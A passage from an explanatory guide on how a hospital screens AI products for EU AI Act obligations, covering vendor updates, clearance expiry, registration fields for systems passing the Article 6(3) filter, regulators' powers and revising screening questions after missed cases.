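Vendor updates are harder to handle because some products change every few weeks, and sending each update through the form would overwhelm the compliance office. The hospital could instead require vendors, by contract, to announce any new function that scores, ranks or recommends people, and it could reopen the case only when they do. If a vendor changes the model without adding a function, the review could wait for the next routine check, unless the hospital cleared the product because of something the old model could not do.

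People will forget to report changes, so a clearance also needs an expiry date. Iowa State University has researchers complete its exemption wizard again every three years, and before certain changes to a study. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022) limits exemptions that the IRB confirms to three years. Three years is probably too long for software. One year, or whenever the contract comes up for renewal, would fit better. The officer should then answer the questions again instead of ticking a box marked "no changes".

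### What vendors must record under the AI Act

A vendor that relies on the Article 6(3) filter has screened and cleared its own product, so its records can help a buyer find missed cases. Before selling the product, the vendor must document its assessment and register the product in an EU database. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, national authorities can demand the assessment, but the public entry does not include it.

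The July amendment kept both duties and shortened the entry. The table compares what providers now have to register, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Information | High-risk system | System that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, intended purpose and status | Yes | Yes |
| Filter condition relied on | Not applicable | Yes |
| Short summary of the reasons for using the filter | Not applicable | No, deleted in July 2026 |
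| Countries where the product is available | Yes | No, deleted in July 2026 |
| Data used and how the system works | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Usually | No |

The most serious loss is the summary of reasons, because an outsider can still see that a vendor relied on the condition for narrow procedural tasks but can no longer see why. The entry also does not have to state that the system does no profiling, even though a system that profiles people cannot use the filter.

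Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control contain even less information. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, they go into a non-public section and omit the condition relied on, so an authority that wants to know the condition has to ask for the assessment.

A careful checker can still use the public entries to spot doubtful cases. Suppose the vendor of the interview assistant registers it as "software for arranging interviews" and cites the narrow procedural task condition. The hospital's lawyer compares that purpose with the brochure, finds the "smart candidate lists" and asks for the full assessment. The vendor does not have to give it to a customer, but the hospital can refuse to buy without it. A researcher could compare entries with brochures for every recruitment product in the database, and look for entries whose stated purpose does not fit the condition they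 cite.

A vendor that never realised its product had a listed use would not register, so a checker could not find it by searching the database alone. The checker would have to find such products in sales catalogues and contract records, then see whether the database lists them. For now, a missing entry means little, because the classification rules do not apply yet. In mid-2026, Data Protection Report still described registration as a duty that would apply once the database became available.

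Authorities have stronger powers than buyers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk must evaluate it, even if the provider classified it as not high-risk. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance, and a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules faces a fine. Authorities can use the database to decide what to check. Germany's regulator also considers complaints when it plans inspections, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*, so a hospital that finds a mismatch can report it to the regulator. The amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

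### From a missed case to a better question

When the hospital finds a missed case, it should first stop or review the AI use, then find out where the screening failed. Rewriting a question on the form will not help if nobody filled in the form for that project, or if the officer answered correctly but the lawyers read the form too late.

When an officer has answered a question wrongly, the most useful step is to ask him what he thought it meant. Suppose he answered no to "Does it rank people?" and so cleared a CV tool, because he thought ranking meant giving each person a mark. The compliance office could change the question to "Does it put some people higher on a list than others?" The University of Wisconsin-Madison revised its self-certification tool in much the same way.

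The misunderstanding behind one wrongly cleared case has probably affected other forms. The compliance office should search the cleared cases for products of the same type, from the same vendor or with the same phrase in the description, and review those too. It should leave any errors found this way out of the estimate from the random sample.

One miss is weak evidence that a question is bad, and if an organisation adds a question after every miss, the form will soon be too long for anyone to read carefully. Temple University (2024) reviews its monitoring results every quarter, looks for trends and designs a response to any that are getting worse. A hospital could likewise collect misses for a few months before changing the form, unless one is serious enough to act on at once.

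Before using the new wording, the compliance office should test it on officers who have not seen the missed case, using both harmless and high-risk projects from its files. A question that flags the CV tool but also flags every alphabetical staff list needs more work. Once the new form is in use, the lawyers have to start a new count of sampled cases, because results from the old form do not show how well the new one works.
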